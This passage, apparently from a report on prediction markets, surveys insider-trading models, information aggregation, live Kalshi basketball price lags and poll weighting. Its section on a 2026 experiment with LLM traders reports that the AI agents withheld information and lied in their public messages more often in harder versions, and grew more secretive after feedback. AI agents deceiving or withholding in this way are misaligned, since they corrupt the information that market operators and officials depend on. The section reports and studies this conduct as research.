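The accountant's continuing profit may look like a contradiction. Caldentey and Stacchetti recall Grossman and Stiglitz's (1980) argument that if the price revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay to become informed, and the price would then have nothing to reveal.

The accountant escapes this problem because he places each order before the price responds to it. The gap he exploits is tiny, but a new one opens whenever the claims change. If auctions become 100 times as frequent, he earns only about a hundredth as much from each, so his expected weekly profit barely changes. It stays close to the standard deviation of the weekly change in value multiplied by the standard deviation of weekly noise trading. If the latter is 100 contracts, his expected profit is √10 × 100, or about $316 a week. This money comes from the noise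 traders, who lose on average because they push the price up when they buy and down when they sell.

However, exact tracking is only a limit that the market approaches as trading becomes more frequent. Caldentey and Stacchetti point out that the limiting strategies are not an equilibrium of the game with continuous trading, because an insider who left no gap between the price and the value would earn nothing. Using their formulas for separate auctions, the long-run variance of the error just after an auction in the example is about 12 with one auction a day, 2.4 with one an hour and 0.3 with one a minute. With an auction every minute, the price is typically wrong by about 56 cents.

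Chau and Vayanos (2008), in *Strong-form efficiency with monopolistic insiders*, find that an insider reveals her information almost immediately, even without any announcement. Their market runs forever, and the insider privately observes the expected growth rate of a company's dividends. Without her, market makers would need a long series of dividends to work out that rate. As trading becomes continuous, the time she takes to reveal it shrinks to zero, but her profits stay above zero.

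In *Monopolistic Insider Trading in a Stationary Market*, Qiao (2009) explains that this insider hurries because she discounts future profits, the dividends gradually reveal what she knows, and her knowledge goes out of date as growth drifts back to its average. Impatience alone would not make her hurry, as the table's fixed-value column shows. New private information must also keep arriving, so that she can still profit after using up her current advantage.

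### Trading costs and infrequent signals

Qiao tests how much this result depends on Chau and Vayanos's other assumptions. The first test adds an hourly trading cost that rises with the square of the trading speed. The insider then trades at a moderate pace, and the market maker's uncertainty stays above zero even with continuous trading. This uncertainty approaches zero only as the trading cost approaches zero.

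In the second test, the insider receives signals less often than she can trade. Between signals she trades much like Kyle's insider, patiently at first and then in a rush to use her information just before the next signal replaces it. Qiao measures the share of her private information that the price does not yet reflect. In numerical examples with a very small trading cost, this share was close to 1 most of the time when signals were one time unit apart, and between 0 and 0.5 when they were 0.2 units apart.

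Signals that arrive at random times produce less of a rush. If an insider waits too long, the next signal may make her information obsolete, so she trades more in the early part of each interval. The price then reflects her information more quickly than when signals arrive on a fixed schedule.

Qiao also finds it implausible that the insider in these models places enormous orders just before a scheduled signal, even if she has hardly any advantage left. She does this because she is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about expected profit and not about how much she might lose. A more cautious insider would trade less, and her information would take longer to reach the price.

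### When the trader has to pay for information

All these insiders receive their information for free. In *Strategic trading and unobservable information acquisition*, Banerjee and Breon-Drish (2020) study a trader who must pay for information and can choose when to buy it. The market again ends at a random time, and the market maker cannot see whether the trader has bought any information.

The market works if the trader can buy slightly more or less precise information at any moment. She buys more precision when noise trading is heavy, because she can then trade larger amounts without moving the price much. Banerjee and Breon-Drish cite evidence consistent with this, including a study in which institutional investors paid unusual attention to a company on days when its shares traded unusually heavily.

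In their model, however, cheaper information does not make the price more accurate. The trader learns faster but still reveals what she knows at the same pace. The price can therefore reflect a smaller share of her knowledge over time, even as it becomes more accurate. The official should not assume that a price has improved just because the leading trader now has a better research tool.

Banerjee and Breon-Drish prove that if information has a fixed price, such as a $1,000 fee for an independent inspection of the bridge, no equilibrium exists in which the trader buys it, at least within a broad class of strategies. Suppose everyone expects her to commission the inspection in week three. Until then, the market maker assumes that orders contain no information and leaves the price unchanged whatever anyone orders. She could secretly commission the inspection in week one and trade any amount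 at the old price.

Now suppose that everyone expects her to commission the inspection immediately. With continuous trading, the equilibrium price rule leaves an informed trader indifferent between trading now and trading a little later. She can therefore put off the inspection for a week without reducing her expected trading gains, and if the truth comes out during that week, she never pays the fee. With an announcement rate of 0.1 per week, the delay saves her about $95 on average, so she will not commission it immediately either. Choosing the date at random does not solve the problem, because she would still gain by delaying when that date came.

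Without an equilibrium, the theory cannot predict how much information the price would contain, though a real market might still work. The problem depends on secrecy, since Banerjee and Breon-Drish found in a companion paper that equilibria can exist when the market maker can detect the purchase of information. A market operator might therefore get a more predictable price by requiring traders to announce when they commission research, even if they keep the findings private.

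### Known, random and absent deadlines

Caldentey and Stacchetti change both the value and the deadline in Kyle's model, so comparing the two models does not show which change speeds up the release of information. In *Stock Market Insider Trading in Continuous Time with Imperfect Dynamic Information*, Danilova (2018) keeps a moving value that the insider observes continuously, but gives the announcement a known date. In her main case, the insider's information comes out in full only on that date, and any smooth trading plan is optimal as long as it brings the price to the true value by then. A moving value therefore does not make the insider hurry when the insider knows the announcement date.

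A random deadline also has little effect if it is unlikely to come soon. In the claims example, raising the average wait for the deadline from 10 weeks to 100 delays T from 7.5 weeks to about 29. With no deadline, something else has to make waiting costly, such as the discounting and ageing information in Chau and Vayanos's model.

The official can use a random deadline only for questions that the city could settle at any time. Nobody can settle a contract on whether the bridge will open by 30 June until it opens or the date passes. But there is always a current total of claims, so the city could have a computer decide each morning, with a fixed probability, whether to publish the total and settle a contract on it that day. The city would have to keep the result secret until publication, because a trader who learned the date in advance could wait again.

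### What a market of AI forecasters would need

Suppose the official replaced the accountant with an AI forecaster that reads the contractors' filings and trades on what it finds. For the price to track the claims as Caldentey and Stacchetti describe, the AI would have to check the filings about as often as the market trades. If it checked once a night while trading went on all day, Qiao's results suggest that it would hold information back, then trade heavily before the next check. Checking at random times should reduce the delay but not remove it.

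If the AI can buy a little more searching at any time, its costs resemble those in the version of Banerjee and Breon-Drish's model that has an equilibrium. A large one-off payment, such as one to build a specialised system or buy a private dataset, brings back the problem of secret timing. Their result also covers a one-off payment for a continuing flow of signals.

The AI would need a large budget and a willingness to risk it. After T, Caldentey and Stacchetti's insider takes the other side of every random order and also trades on each change in value. With noise trading of 100 contracts a week, the standard deviation of the resulting change in its position is about 450 contracts after ten weeks and keeps growing. A position limit or an instruction to avoid large losses would eventually stop the AI from correcting the price.

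Somebody also has to lose money to the AI. Its expected profit is proportional to the amount of noise trading, so if every participant were a careful forecaster, it would have no reason to trade, and the operator would have to pay for information another way. The noise traders' orders also hide the AI's orders, unless the operator publishes who traded what. *Kyle Meets Friedman* examines a related case, in which an investor who keeps receiving private information must disclose the size of each trade afterwards.

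The market maker, which could itself be an AI, has the hardest requirement to meet: it must know how volatile the claims are, how much random trading to expect and how the informed AI behaves. If it overestimates the share of informed orders, random trades will move the price too far, and the official will see price swings that don't reflect new evidence. It also has to know that there is only one informed trader, because competition among several would change how fast information comes out. Finally, the announcement has to reveal the true total. A self-resolving market doesn't do this, because it pays traders without checking the outcome.

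## Markets with several partly informed traders, human and AI

The accountant in the previous section knew the answer when he started trading, but more often nobody does. An engineer may know that the steel is late and an accountant may know that the overtime budget is gone, but neither can tell from that alone whether the bridge will open by 30 June. To be useful to the official, a market has to combine what the traders know, even though they see only each other's effect on the price.

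Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for many contracts a market combines its traders' private information, even when there are only a few traders and they all try to profit from what they know. He assumes that the traders share a prior and receive all their private information before trading starts, that their combined information determines the contract's value, and that trading ends at a known time. Under these assumptions, the price of a "separable" contract converges to that value in every equilibrium.

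The proof covers a version of Kyle's market and a simpler one that uses the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule. The simpler market has no noise traders, so the operator pays for information instead. The operator posts an opening price, and the traders take turns changing it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the amount by which her change improved the score, or pays the amount by which it worsened it. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.25 − 0.04 = $0.21 if the bridge opens in time and loses 0.64 − 0.25 = $0.39 if it doesn't. If she thinks only of the current turn, she does best by setting the price to her own probability. The payments add up to the opening error minus the final error, so an operator who opens at 0.5 never pays out more than 25 cents in total.

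### Two coins and a price that never moves

A contract is non-separable if, for some prior, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount v whatever she has seen, even though it may turn out to be worth something else. Otherwise, it is separable. Whether a contract is separable depends on what each trader can observe as well as on what the contract pays.

The standard example of a market failing to combine what its traders know goes back to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis and uses two fair coins. Two traders each see a different coin, and the contract pays $1 if the coins differ. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, the other coin is equally likely to match or differ, so she expects the contract to pay 50 cents on average. If the market opens at 50 cents, neither trader can expect to gain by moving the price, so it stays there until the end, although the two of them together know exactly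 what the contract will pay.

Something similar could happen with the bridge. Suppose two firms are each building half of it, and each has picked one of two bolt patterns without telling the other. The bridge will open on time only if the patterns match. An official who saw the price stay at 0.5 for weeks might wrongly conclude that nobody knew anything, even though each firm knew its own pattern.

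As with the panel's two dice, even a slight bias in one coin would break the deadlock, because a trader's move could reveal what she saw. Ostrovsky notes that for almost every prior, the scoring-rule market pools the traders' information even for non-separable contracts, as long as traders do not randomise. Whether it also does so when they randomise is an open question. But the incentive to trade can be very weak. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time, the trader who sees the other coin puts the chance that the coins differ at 0.4 or 0.6, and under the Brier score she expects to gain only one cent by moving the price there from 0.5. If it lands heads 51% of the time, she expects to gain a hundredth of a cent, so any trading fee would stop her from trading.

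Many ordinary contracts are separable. If each trader knows the cost of one part of the bridge, a contract on the total cost is separable, and so is one that pays if the total exceeds some limit. So is a contract that pays only if every inspection succeeds, when each trader knows the result of one inspection. News that is good for one of these contracts never becomes bad because of what the other traders know, unlike in the coin example, where heads is good or bad news depending on the other coin.

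### Where the proof needs fixed information

Ostrovsky imagines an observer who shares the traders' prior, knows their strategies and sees only the prices. Her probabilities for the states of the world are martingales that stay between 0 and 1, so they must eventually settle. If they settle while two values of the contract are still possible, at least one trader has information that makes their expectation differ from the price, because the contract is separable. That trader can expect to gain at least some fixed amount by correcting the price.

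Since the observer's beliefs have nearly stopped changing, the same trader has much the same opportunity to profit at each of her later turns. But the market can pay out only a limited total, so the gains still to come must shrink towards zero. The trader would therefore be repeatedly passing up profits, which cannot happen in equilibrium. So the observer must end up certain of the contract's value, and the price must approach that value, or even the observer could profit by correcting it.

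The recurring opportunity requires fixed information. If traders learn nothing new from outside, the observer's beliefs and the traders' original observations determine what every trader believes. Once the observer's beliefs settle, so does each trader's advantage. If private news kept arriving, one trader could lose an advantage by the next round while another gained one. The observer's beliefs about a fixed target would still settle eventually, but the price could remain one piece of news behind what the traders jointly knew. If the target moved, her beliefs might never settle.

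The theorem also assumes infinitely many trading rounds before the close, at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Ostrovsky shows that in a version of Kyle's market with a finite number of equally spaced rounds, the last price gets arbitrarily close to the right value as the number of rounds grows. With several informed traders, this holds only under an extra condition that rules out equilibria in which one trader's presence keeps prices far from that value.

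### Buying signals between trades

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, keep the answer fixed but let a trader pay for an extra private signal about it before each trade. With this option, a market can get stuck only if all traders expect the same value and none finds any signal worth its cost.

In one of their examples, a little research is enough to move a stuck price. In the bridge version, a contract pays $1 for each week of delay, and the delay will be 0, 1, 2 or 3 weeks with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows only whether the number of weeks is odd or even. The other knows only whether it is extreme (0 or 3) or in the middle (1 or 2). Whichever answer each has, both expect a delay of 1.5 weeks, so the price stays at $1.50.

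Research is worth more to the second trader when the delay is extreme, because she then has to choose between 0 and 3 rather than between 1 and 2. At some costs she will pay for research only when the delay is extreme. The other trader can then infer from her trade that the delay is 0 or 3, and because he knows whether it is odd or even, he can work out the answer and profit without paying for research. Galanis and Mikhalishchev calculate that when their cost parameter falls below 4.5, the market jumps to perfect accuracy, whereas the average of separate forecasts improves only gradually.

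More generally, they prove that if a contract pays a different amount in every possible state, cheap enough research makes the price converge to the true value in every equilibrium, regardless of what each trader knows at the start. Yes/no contracts don't have this guarantee. The contract in the two-coin market pays $1 in two of the four states and nothing in the other two, and for any positive cost of research there is a prior at which the traders get stuck. Suppose both traders put the chance of a $1 payout at 0.99 whatever they have seen. Under the Brier score, even a perfect answer would be worth only about a cent to either of them. If research costs more than that, neither pays for it, and the price is badly wrong one time in a hundred, which is a much milder failure than a price stuck at 0.5.

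The official might therefore do better to ask how many weeks late the bridge will be than whether it will be late. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a "state" in the model also includes what each trader knows. If two states have the same delay but differ in what the traders know, the payout is the same in both, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Three AI traders and a question they could answer together

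These results all assume traders who can work out what every trade implies. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested how far language models can do this. Three AI traders took turns trading on whether a company's quarterly profits would exceed 1 million, in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. The answer depended on whether sales had exceeded 1 million in countries A, B and C. Each was equally likely to be yes or no, and each trader knew part of the answer. The prompt also listed how far various trades would move the price, so that poor arithmetic would not distort the results.

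The question had four versions, all separable, so the theory predicts that the price will reach the truth in each. In the first three, each trader knew the sales result for one country. In the fourth and hardest, each trader knew the results for two countries, and the company met its profit target only if exactly two of the three results were yes. All three were yes, so the correct price was 0.

The third trader can work this out in the hardest version, but only from two prices that look uninformative:

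- The first trader sees that B and C are yes. The answer depends on A, so it sets the price to 0.5. The others can infer that B and C are not both no, because the price would then have been 0.
- The second trader sees that A and C are yes and also leaves the price at 0.5. Had C been no, it would have inferred that B was yes and known the answer. So C must be yes.
- The third trader sees that A and B are yes, infers that C is too, and sets the price to 0.

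Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from the small open models gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models formed twelve teams, eight with three copies of one model and four with a mix of models. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds and opened at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Some traders could post public messages. Galanis told some traders to maximise profit over the whole market and others to maximise it over the current round only.

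The measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the final price of the outcome that occurred. A price of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a price of zero gives 34.5, the maximum that Galanis allows. The median error was 0.09, which corresponds to a price of 0.91 for the correct outcome. The mean was 5.2, because some markets ended with a price near zero for the correct outcome. The average Brier score was 0.266, barely better than the 0.274 for the arbitrary opening prices.

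The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easier versions, about 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average Brier score fell to 0.149. The table compares these teams with the four most capable teams from January.

| Version | Company meets its target if | Actual results | January: price within 0.1 of the truth | April: price within 0.1 of the truth |
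|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | All yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All are yes | C is no | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All are yes | All yes | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, greater capability mostly changed how the markets failed. Across all the January teams, 30% of these markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 38% ended near 0.5. In April the figures were 10% and 66%. A price near 0.5 is safer for the official than one near the wrong answer, but it could mean either that the traders lack the evidence or that they have it and cannot combine it.

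Capability was also the only thing that clearly helped in the January markets. The teams ranged from 7 to 46 on an index of general capability, and each extra point lowered the mean error by about 0.22. The median market did not improve, so the gain came from avoiding very large errors. Markets were no more accurate when they ran longer or when traders were told to plan ahead. The opening price made no difference on average, but in the hardest version the worst markets did worse when they opened closer to the truth.

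Public messages made no detectable difference either, probably because the traders told each other too little. Their public messages averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private reasoning, and a model that judged the messages found more withholding and lying in the harder versions. The theory also predicts no difference, because trading alone should reveal everything. But in the harder versions trading did not reveal everything, and honest messages from all three traders would have settled the question.

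A trader can safely reveal what it knows on its last turn, because it has no later trades to protect. The first two traders did not reliably do this. Openness rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the three possible market lengths listed in the prompt. This happened even in nine-round markets, where the trader in round 6 would trade again. The third trader always acts in those rounds, so its position may explain part of the pattern, but none of the traders seems to have planned around its own last turn.

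In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what had and hadn't worked in the first set, including that public messages had made no difference. Accuracy did not improve, and the traders became more secretive.

Human traders also leave private information unused. Galanis cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the traders' private information. Other experiments suggest that most people can manage at most two steps of reasoning about what others know, and the AI teams began to fail at roughly the same number of steps.

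### Forecasting the forecasts of others

The AI traders had an easier task than traders in most real markets, because no news arrived after the start. Suppose instead that the engineer and the accountant each receive a noisy private reading of the contractors' claims every day, and both trade on the total. If the price rises on Tuesday, the engineer cannot tell, as on the panel, whether the accountant has new evidence or is echoing her own purchase on Monday. To work this out, she needs to know what he took her purchase to mean, so she has to estimate his estimate of her estimate. He has the same difficulty with her trades, so she also has to estimate his estimate of her estimate of his, and so on without end.

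Economists call this the problem of forecasting the forecasts of others, after work by Robert Townsend. In the four versions of the AI market, the chain of forecasts about forecasts is finite, because each trade rules out some of a small number of possibilities. When news keeps arriving, each day adds unknowns before the traders have resolved the old ones. A single forecaster with a simple model can summarise all past readings in a running estimate and its margin of error. Several traders may need more than any fixed list of numbers, because each level of the chain can depend on past news in a different way.

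*Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) makes a class of these problems solvable by tracking beliefs about the original random events instead of beliefs about beliefs. The paper compares this to a poker player who could try to model what her opponents think about her hand, what they think she thinks about theirs, and so on. She could instead track what each player can know about the order of the shuffled cards. If she knows how that knowledge depends on the true order, she can work out every level of beliefs about beliefs.

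The model's random events are the shocks to the quantity itself and the errors in each player's readings. Beliefs and actions respond to each shock in a fixed way that a computer can work out in advance. The computer starts with a guess at the response rules, finds each player's best reply and repeats until the rules stop changing, which took 19 rounds in the main example. The explicit solution requires that quantities evolve linearly, noise is normally distributed and penalties rise with the square of the error. The players must also know the model.

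Babichenko applies the method to two players who push a randomly moving quantity in opposite directions, one towards +1 and the other towards −1. Effort lowers a player's own payoff, and each player sees only a noisy private reading of the quantity. Pushing also changes the opponent's readings, so each player has a reason to push harder or less hard to mislead the other.

Both players are better off if they receive one pooled signal as precise as their two private signals combined. The gain is about ten times as large as in a version where both want the quantity at 0. Better estimates bring the same benefit in both versions, so Babichenko attributes the rest of the gain to the players no longer trying to manipulate each other's beliefs.

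However, giving one player all the information is sometimes better than dividing it evenly. When one player's cost of pushing is a quarter of the other's and a planner has a fixed amount of signal precision to distribute, total costs are lowest if the lower-cost player gets all of it. Even the uninformed player gains, because the two waste less effort fighting each other. Giving all the precision to the higher-cost player is the worst choice.

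This is a contest over the outcome rather than a market, and the gains are savings for the players, not a better forecast for an official. Babichenko mentions strategic trading as an extension but does not solve it. In the bridge example, the closest case would be a contractor and a city department that both influence the schedule and want different opening dates. If the official gave both the same inspection log, each would have less to gain from misleading the other. This extra benefit disappears if nobody's actions affect what the others observe, so a panel whose members cannot influence the inspection reports they rely on would gain only the smaller benefit of better estimates.

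## Live basketball contracts on Kalshi, where news arrives every minute

In the markets described so far, traders had to work out each other's private evidence from prices. Traders betting on a live basketball game hardly need to, because everyone can see the score. If the price is slow to reflect the score, the cause must be something else, such as slow reactions or the cost of trading.

The economists Giovanni Angelini and Luca De Angelis measured this delay in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, using Kalshi contracts on National Basketball Association (NBA) games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Each contract pays $1 if a named team wins. The data cover 1,438 games, with one contract per team, for a total of 2,876 contracts and 409,512 contract-minutes (one contract observed for one minute). The economists took the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers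 as the price and matched it to a timestamped record of every shot, foul and turnover.

Prices moved in the right direction. When a team outscored its opponent over a minute, its contract rose by 2.8 cents on average. A three-point shot added 3.7 cents and a change of lead added 4.5 cents, and bad news lowered the price by almost the same amounts. These averages don't show whether prices moved far enough.

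### A benchmark that moves with the game

The question of who will win stays the same throughout a game, but the probability that the public evidence supports changes with every basket. A good price should track that probability. Since nobody can observe it directly, Angelini and De Angelis estimated it with a logit model, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability. The inputs include the last price before the game, the score, the time left, which team is at home and who has scored recently. The formula lets a two-point lead count for more with one minute left than with forty.

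They divided the games into five groups and calculated the probabilities for each group from a model fitted to the other four, so no game's result affected its own benchmark. They also left the live price out of the model, because otherwise they would have been comparing the price partly with itself. The benchmark's Brier score was 0.164, the same as the live price's. The last pre-game price, if kept throughout the game, scored 0.211.

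Let p be the price, q the benchmark and Δ a change over one minute. The updating equation is

Δp = λΔq + ρm + η,

where m is the price minus the benchmark one minute earlier, and η is unpredictable noise. If λ = 1, the price responds fully within the minute. If λ is below 1, it responds too little, and a negative ρ would mean that the price later moves back towards the benchmark.

Angelini and De Angelis estimated λ at 0.638, after controlling for the previous price and benchmark, the state of the game and trading conditions. They then calculated the part of the benchmark's move that the price did not match in each minute, Δq − Δp. This gap predicted further price changes in the same direction, equal to 15% of the gap after one minute, 19.5% after five and 24% after fifteen.

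### When the benchmark rises by ten points

Suppose a team's price and benchmark are both at 50, and a few quick baskets lift the benchmark to 60. The estimates imply the following average path.

| Time | Benchmark | Price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the baskets | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| End of that minute | 60.0 | 56.4 | 3.6 |
| Five minutes later | 59.0 | 57.1 | 1.9 |

In five minutes, the price closes only 0.7 points of its 3.6-point gap to the benchmark. The gap also narrows because the benchmark falls back by about a point.

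Angelini and De Angelis also subtract later changes in the benchmark from the drift, which leaves 46% of the gap after five minutes. They treat this as the stronger test because it is meant to remove the effect of later news. But more than half of that 46% comes from the benchmark moving towards the price. A correct probability is a martingale, so nobody should be able to predict that it will fall. The predictable fall suggests that the benchmark had risen too far and that traders were partly right not to follow it.

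### Visible events, thin markets and trading costs

The price usually responded more completely to events that were hard to miss. When trading was about as cheap and active as average, the shortfall was 0.6 points smaller after a lead change and a full point smaller after a team scored eight unanswered points. This advantage shrank in illiquid markets, which had few trades and a wide gap between the best buying and selling offers. Illiquidity one standard deviation above average removed about 0.4 of the 0.6 points for a lead change. Traders in an illiquid market may notice the event just as quickly but find it expensive to act on.

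The price did not correct faster after thin trading either. If anything, it closed slightly less of the gap over fifteen minutes.

The spread also prevents an easy profit from the drift. In the ten-point example, suppose the spread is two cents. A trader who buys after the baskets pays 57.4 cents. Five minutes later the midpoint is 57.1, but she can sell for only 56.1, so she loses 1.3 cents. In the data, when the gap was at least two points, the midpoint moved 0.87 cents in the expected direction over five minutes, but a trader who paid the spread lost 0.92 cents.

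These costs explain why traders do not remove the drift within minutes, but they do not fully explain why the price stays so far below the benchmark. A trader who bought at 57.4 cents and held the contract to the end of the game would pay trading costs only when buying. If the team's true chance were 60%, she would gain 2.6 cents on average, before any exchange fees. Either traders are passing up this profit or the true chance is below 60%.

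### How much of the lag is real

The benchmark may overshoot because the inputs that Angelini and De Angelis list do not include which team has the ball. Suppose that having the ball is worth half a point. A team with the ball in a tied game is then effectively half a point ahead. If it scores two points, the other team gets the ball, so its lead is effectively 1.5 points. The score has changed by two points, but the team's position has improved by only one. A benchmark based on the score would rise too much and then, on average, fall back when the opponent took its turn. A price that moved half as far as the benchmark could be right.

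The economists tried four other versions of the benchmark, including one that left out recent scoring, and λ stayed between 0.637 and 0.698. But these versions use much the same information about the game, so they could share the same error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, warn against judging sports traders by a forecast based on score and time, since traders may also know about injuries and foul trouble. Football gives another reason for caution. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, gave a model the market's prices at kick-off and updated it with goals and shots. Over 280 English matches, it picked the eventual result 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for live Betfair prices.

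Random error in the benchmark could also produce a λ of 0.64 even if prices responded perfectly, but only if it accounted for about 36% of the variance in the benchmark's one-minute changes. The equal Brier scores do not show whether it did, because a price that is wrong by 3.6 percentage points scores only 0.0013 worse on average.

Delayed data could also lower λ. If prices adjusted instantly but each recorded price were 22 seconds older than the game state paired with it, about 36% of each minute's news would be missing from that minute's price change, which again gives 0.64. But the missing part should then arrive almost in full during the next minute, and only 15% of the gap did. A delay of a few seconds is more believable. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), for example, the software that collected the order books returned to each market every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds.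 A five-second mismatch would lower λ from 1 to about 0.92.

The drift in the price is better evidence of a real lag, because random errors in the benchmark would not make the price rise later. A quote that briefly jumps for no reason and then returns could also produce a gap followed by a correction. But when the economists kept only contracts with narrow spreads and recent trades, the average later move in the midpoint barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.37 cents.

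If the fifteen-minute drift measures the whole real shortfall, the price in the example should have risen by about 7.2 points. It rose by 6.4 in the first minute, which is 88% of the full response rather than 64%. This rough calculation would understate the lag if some of the correction took longer than fifteen minutes, but the evidence for a shortfall of around one point is much firmer than the evidence for one of 3.6 points.

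### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In their first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. People reacted too little to the card when the decks were very different, but when the decks were nearly identical, and the card was therefore very weak evidence, they reacted as if it were twice as strong as it was.

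An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), puts the switch at a card that indicates the right deck 64% of the time. (λ on Kalshi was also 0.64, but this is a coincidence.) On their fitted curve, a card that is right 55% of the time moves people from 50% to about 56%, while one that is right 90% of the time moves them only to about 83%. The proposed explanation is that people know which way to revise but are unsure how far, so they lean towards a medium-sized revision.

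The same pattern appeared when Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances of winning at different points in an imaginary NBA game. A basket usually matters little in the first quarter and a lot in the fourth. The fans overreacted early and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter. They knew only what the researchers had told them, so hidden knowledge about injuries cannot explain the result.

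For real markets, the researchers compared price movement with the fall in uncertainty, a method that requires no benchmark. They used prices from about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices generally moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified when resolution was far off, but tended to move too little as it approached.

The Kalshi estimates fit this pattern only at the end of the game. The response was 0.64 in the first quarter, 0.66 in the second and 0.67 in the third. In the fourth quarter it was 0.70, except in the last five minutes of games within five points, when it dropped to 0.51. If traders had overreacted early, the first-quarter response should have been above 1. But a benchmark that overstates the value of every basket would lower all the estimates and could hide an early overreaction. It could also explain part of the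 final drop, because having the ball matters most in a close finish. Applying the movement test to the Kalshi prices would help settle this.

### Football prices after a goal

Several studies of football betting avoid the need for a benchmark. Reade and Croxson (2013), in *Information and Efficiency*, looked at goals scored just before half-time. Play stops at half-time, so a price that had not fully responded to the goal should keep drifting during the break. They found no drift and concluded that prices update "swiftly and fully".

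*How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2020) uses shots that hit the goalpost, where luck largely decides whether the ball goes in. Gauriot and Page found 5,176 such shots in matches on Betfair between 2006 and 2014, of which 970 went in, and compared shots from almost the same spot on the pitch. If prices had responded too little to goals, people who bought the scoring team's contract just after a goal would have earned more than people who bought after a near miss.

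The difference averaged 1.1 cents per $1 contract, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.1, so it could easily be zero. If a goal raised a team's chance by 20 points and prices responded at the Kalshi rate of 0.64, the price would rise about 7 cents too little.

The one large exception came after goals in the last 15 minutes that turned a draw into a lead, when the price was about 17 cents too low. Most of this error disappeared quickly, but some remained after five minutes. Traders may have run short of money, since these goals caused heavy trading and made the contract much more expensive. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that prices underreact when traders start with different beliefs and can stake only limited amounts. These conditions would also make underreaction more likely after a late basket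 in a close game.

Clegg and colleagues note that Betfair suspends football trading after a goal and clears all waiting orders. Traders get a moment to think, and no old offers remain when trading resumes. This may explain some of the difference between football and basketball markets, since a basketball market could hardly stop for every basket. The football evidence is not unanimous, however. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) cites a study in which mispricing after the first goal grew with how surprising the goal was.

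### Reading a price just after news

Suppose a favourable inspection report moves the bridge contract from 50 to 56 cents within a minute. Evidence from liquid sports markets suggests that the official can usually trust the direction of the move at once, and it supports correcting the size by perhaps a cent. Dividing the six-cent rise by 0.64 would put the price above 59, which is a much larger correction.

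Even that correction is small compared with the ordinary movement of a live price. The formula that Xi and colleagues use for Kalshi contracts implies that, with an hour left and a price of 56 cents, the price typically changes by about 14 cents over the next five minutes, compared with an expected drift of 0.7 cents in the ten-point example. Further movement after a piece of news is therefore mostly a response to later news, and we can't tell from a single price path how much of it is delayed reaction.

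How much a price jumps also depends on the subject. In the data that Xi and colleagues analysed, large moves in sports contracts clustered around events, while contracts on economic statistics moved more smoothly, often towards a scheduled release. More than a day before resolution, volatility was roughly flat and depended more on spreads and trading activity than on how close the deadline was.

The official should allow for a longer lag when the news is decisive, the spread is wide and few people are trading. The quoted price may then be several cents behind, or much more, as it was after late goals. A bridge report is also harder to interpret than a basket, and the sports studies don't show how many hours traders will need to read it. If the report appears in the evening and no other news is due overnight, she can use the night as Reade and Croxson used the half-time break, and check whether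 the price is still drifting in the same direction by morning.

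## Forecasting polls and expert tournaments that stay open for months

If a forecaster in a prediction poll says 80% in March and never returns, a plain average still includes that answer in June. Old trades have little effect on a market's price, because the newest orders set it. Whoever runs the poll has to decide how long an answer counts, and this choice can change the result even when no forecaster has changed their mind.

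### Discounting old answers

The best-known rules come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, sets out one version of the formula. It keeps only the most recent 72% of the forecasts on a question. It then weights each one by the forecaster's past accuracy multiplied by how often she has updated on this question. Both scores run from 0.1 to 1, so a forecaster with the lowest score on both counts for a hundredth as much as one with the highest. Finally, the formula pushes the weighted average p away from one half:

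p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5).

The adjustment raises an average forecast of 0.70 to 0.78. If forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, the pooled forecast should be more confident than their average, as in the example of the two people who each saw a different coin toss land heads.

Martin applied the formula to 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions from the tournament. He expected statistical models with more inputs to beat it, but none did. He measured the chance that the formula gives a higher number to a case that ended in yes than to one that ended in no, which came to 0.985. This measure depends only on how the formula ranks the cases. The result therefore supports the averaging and weighting but is no evidence for the last step, which pushes every number away from one half without changing the ranking.

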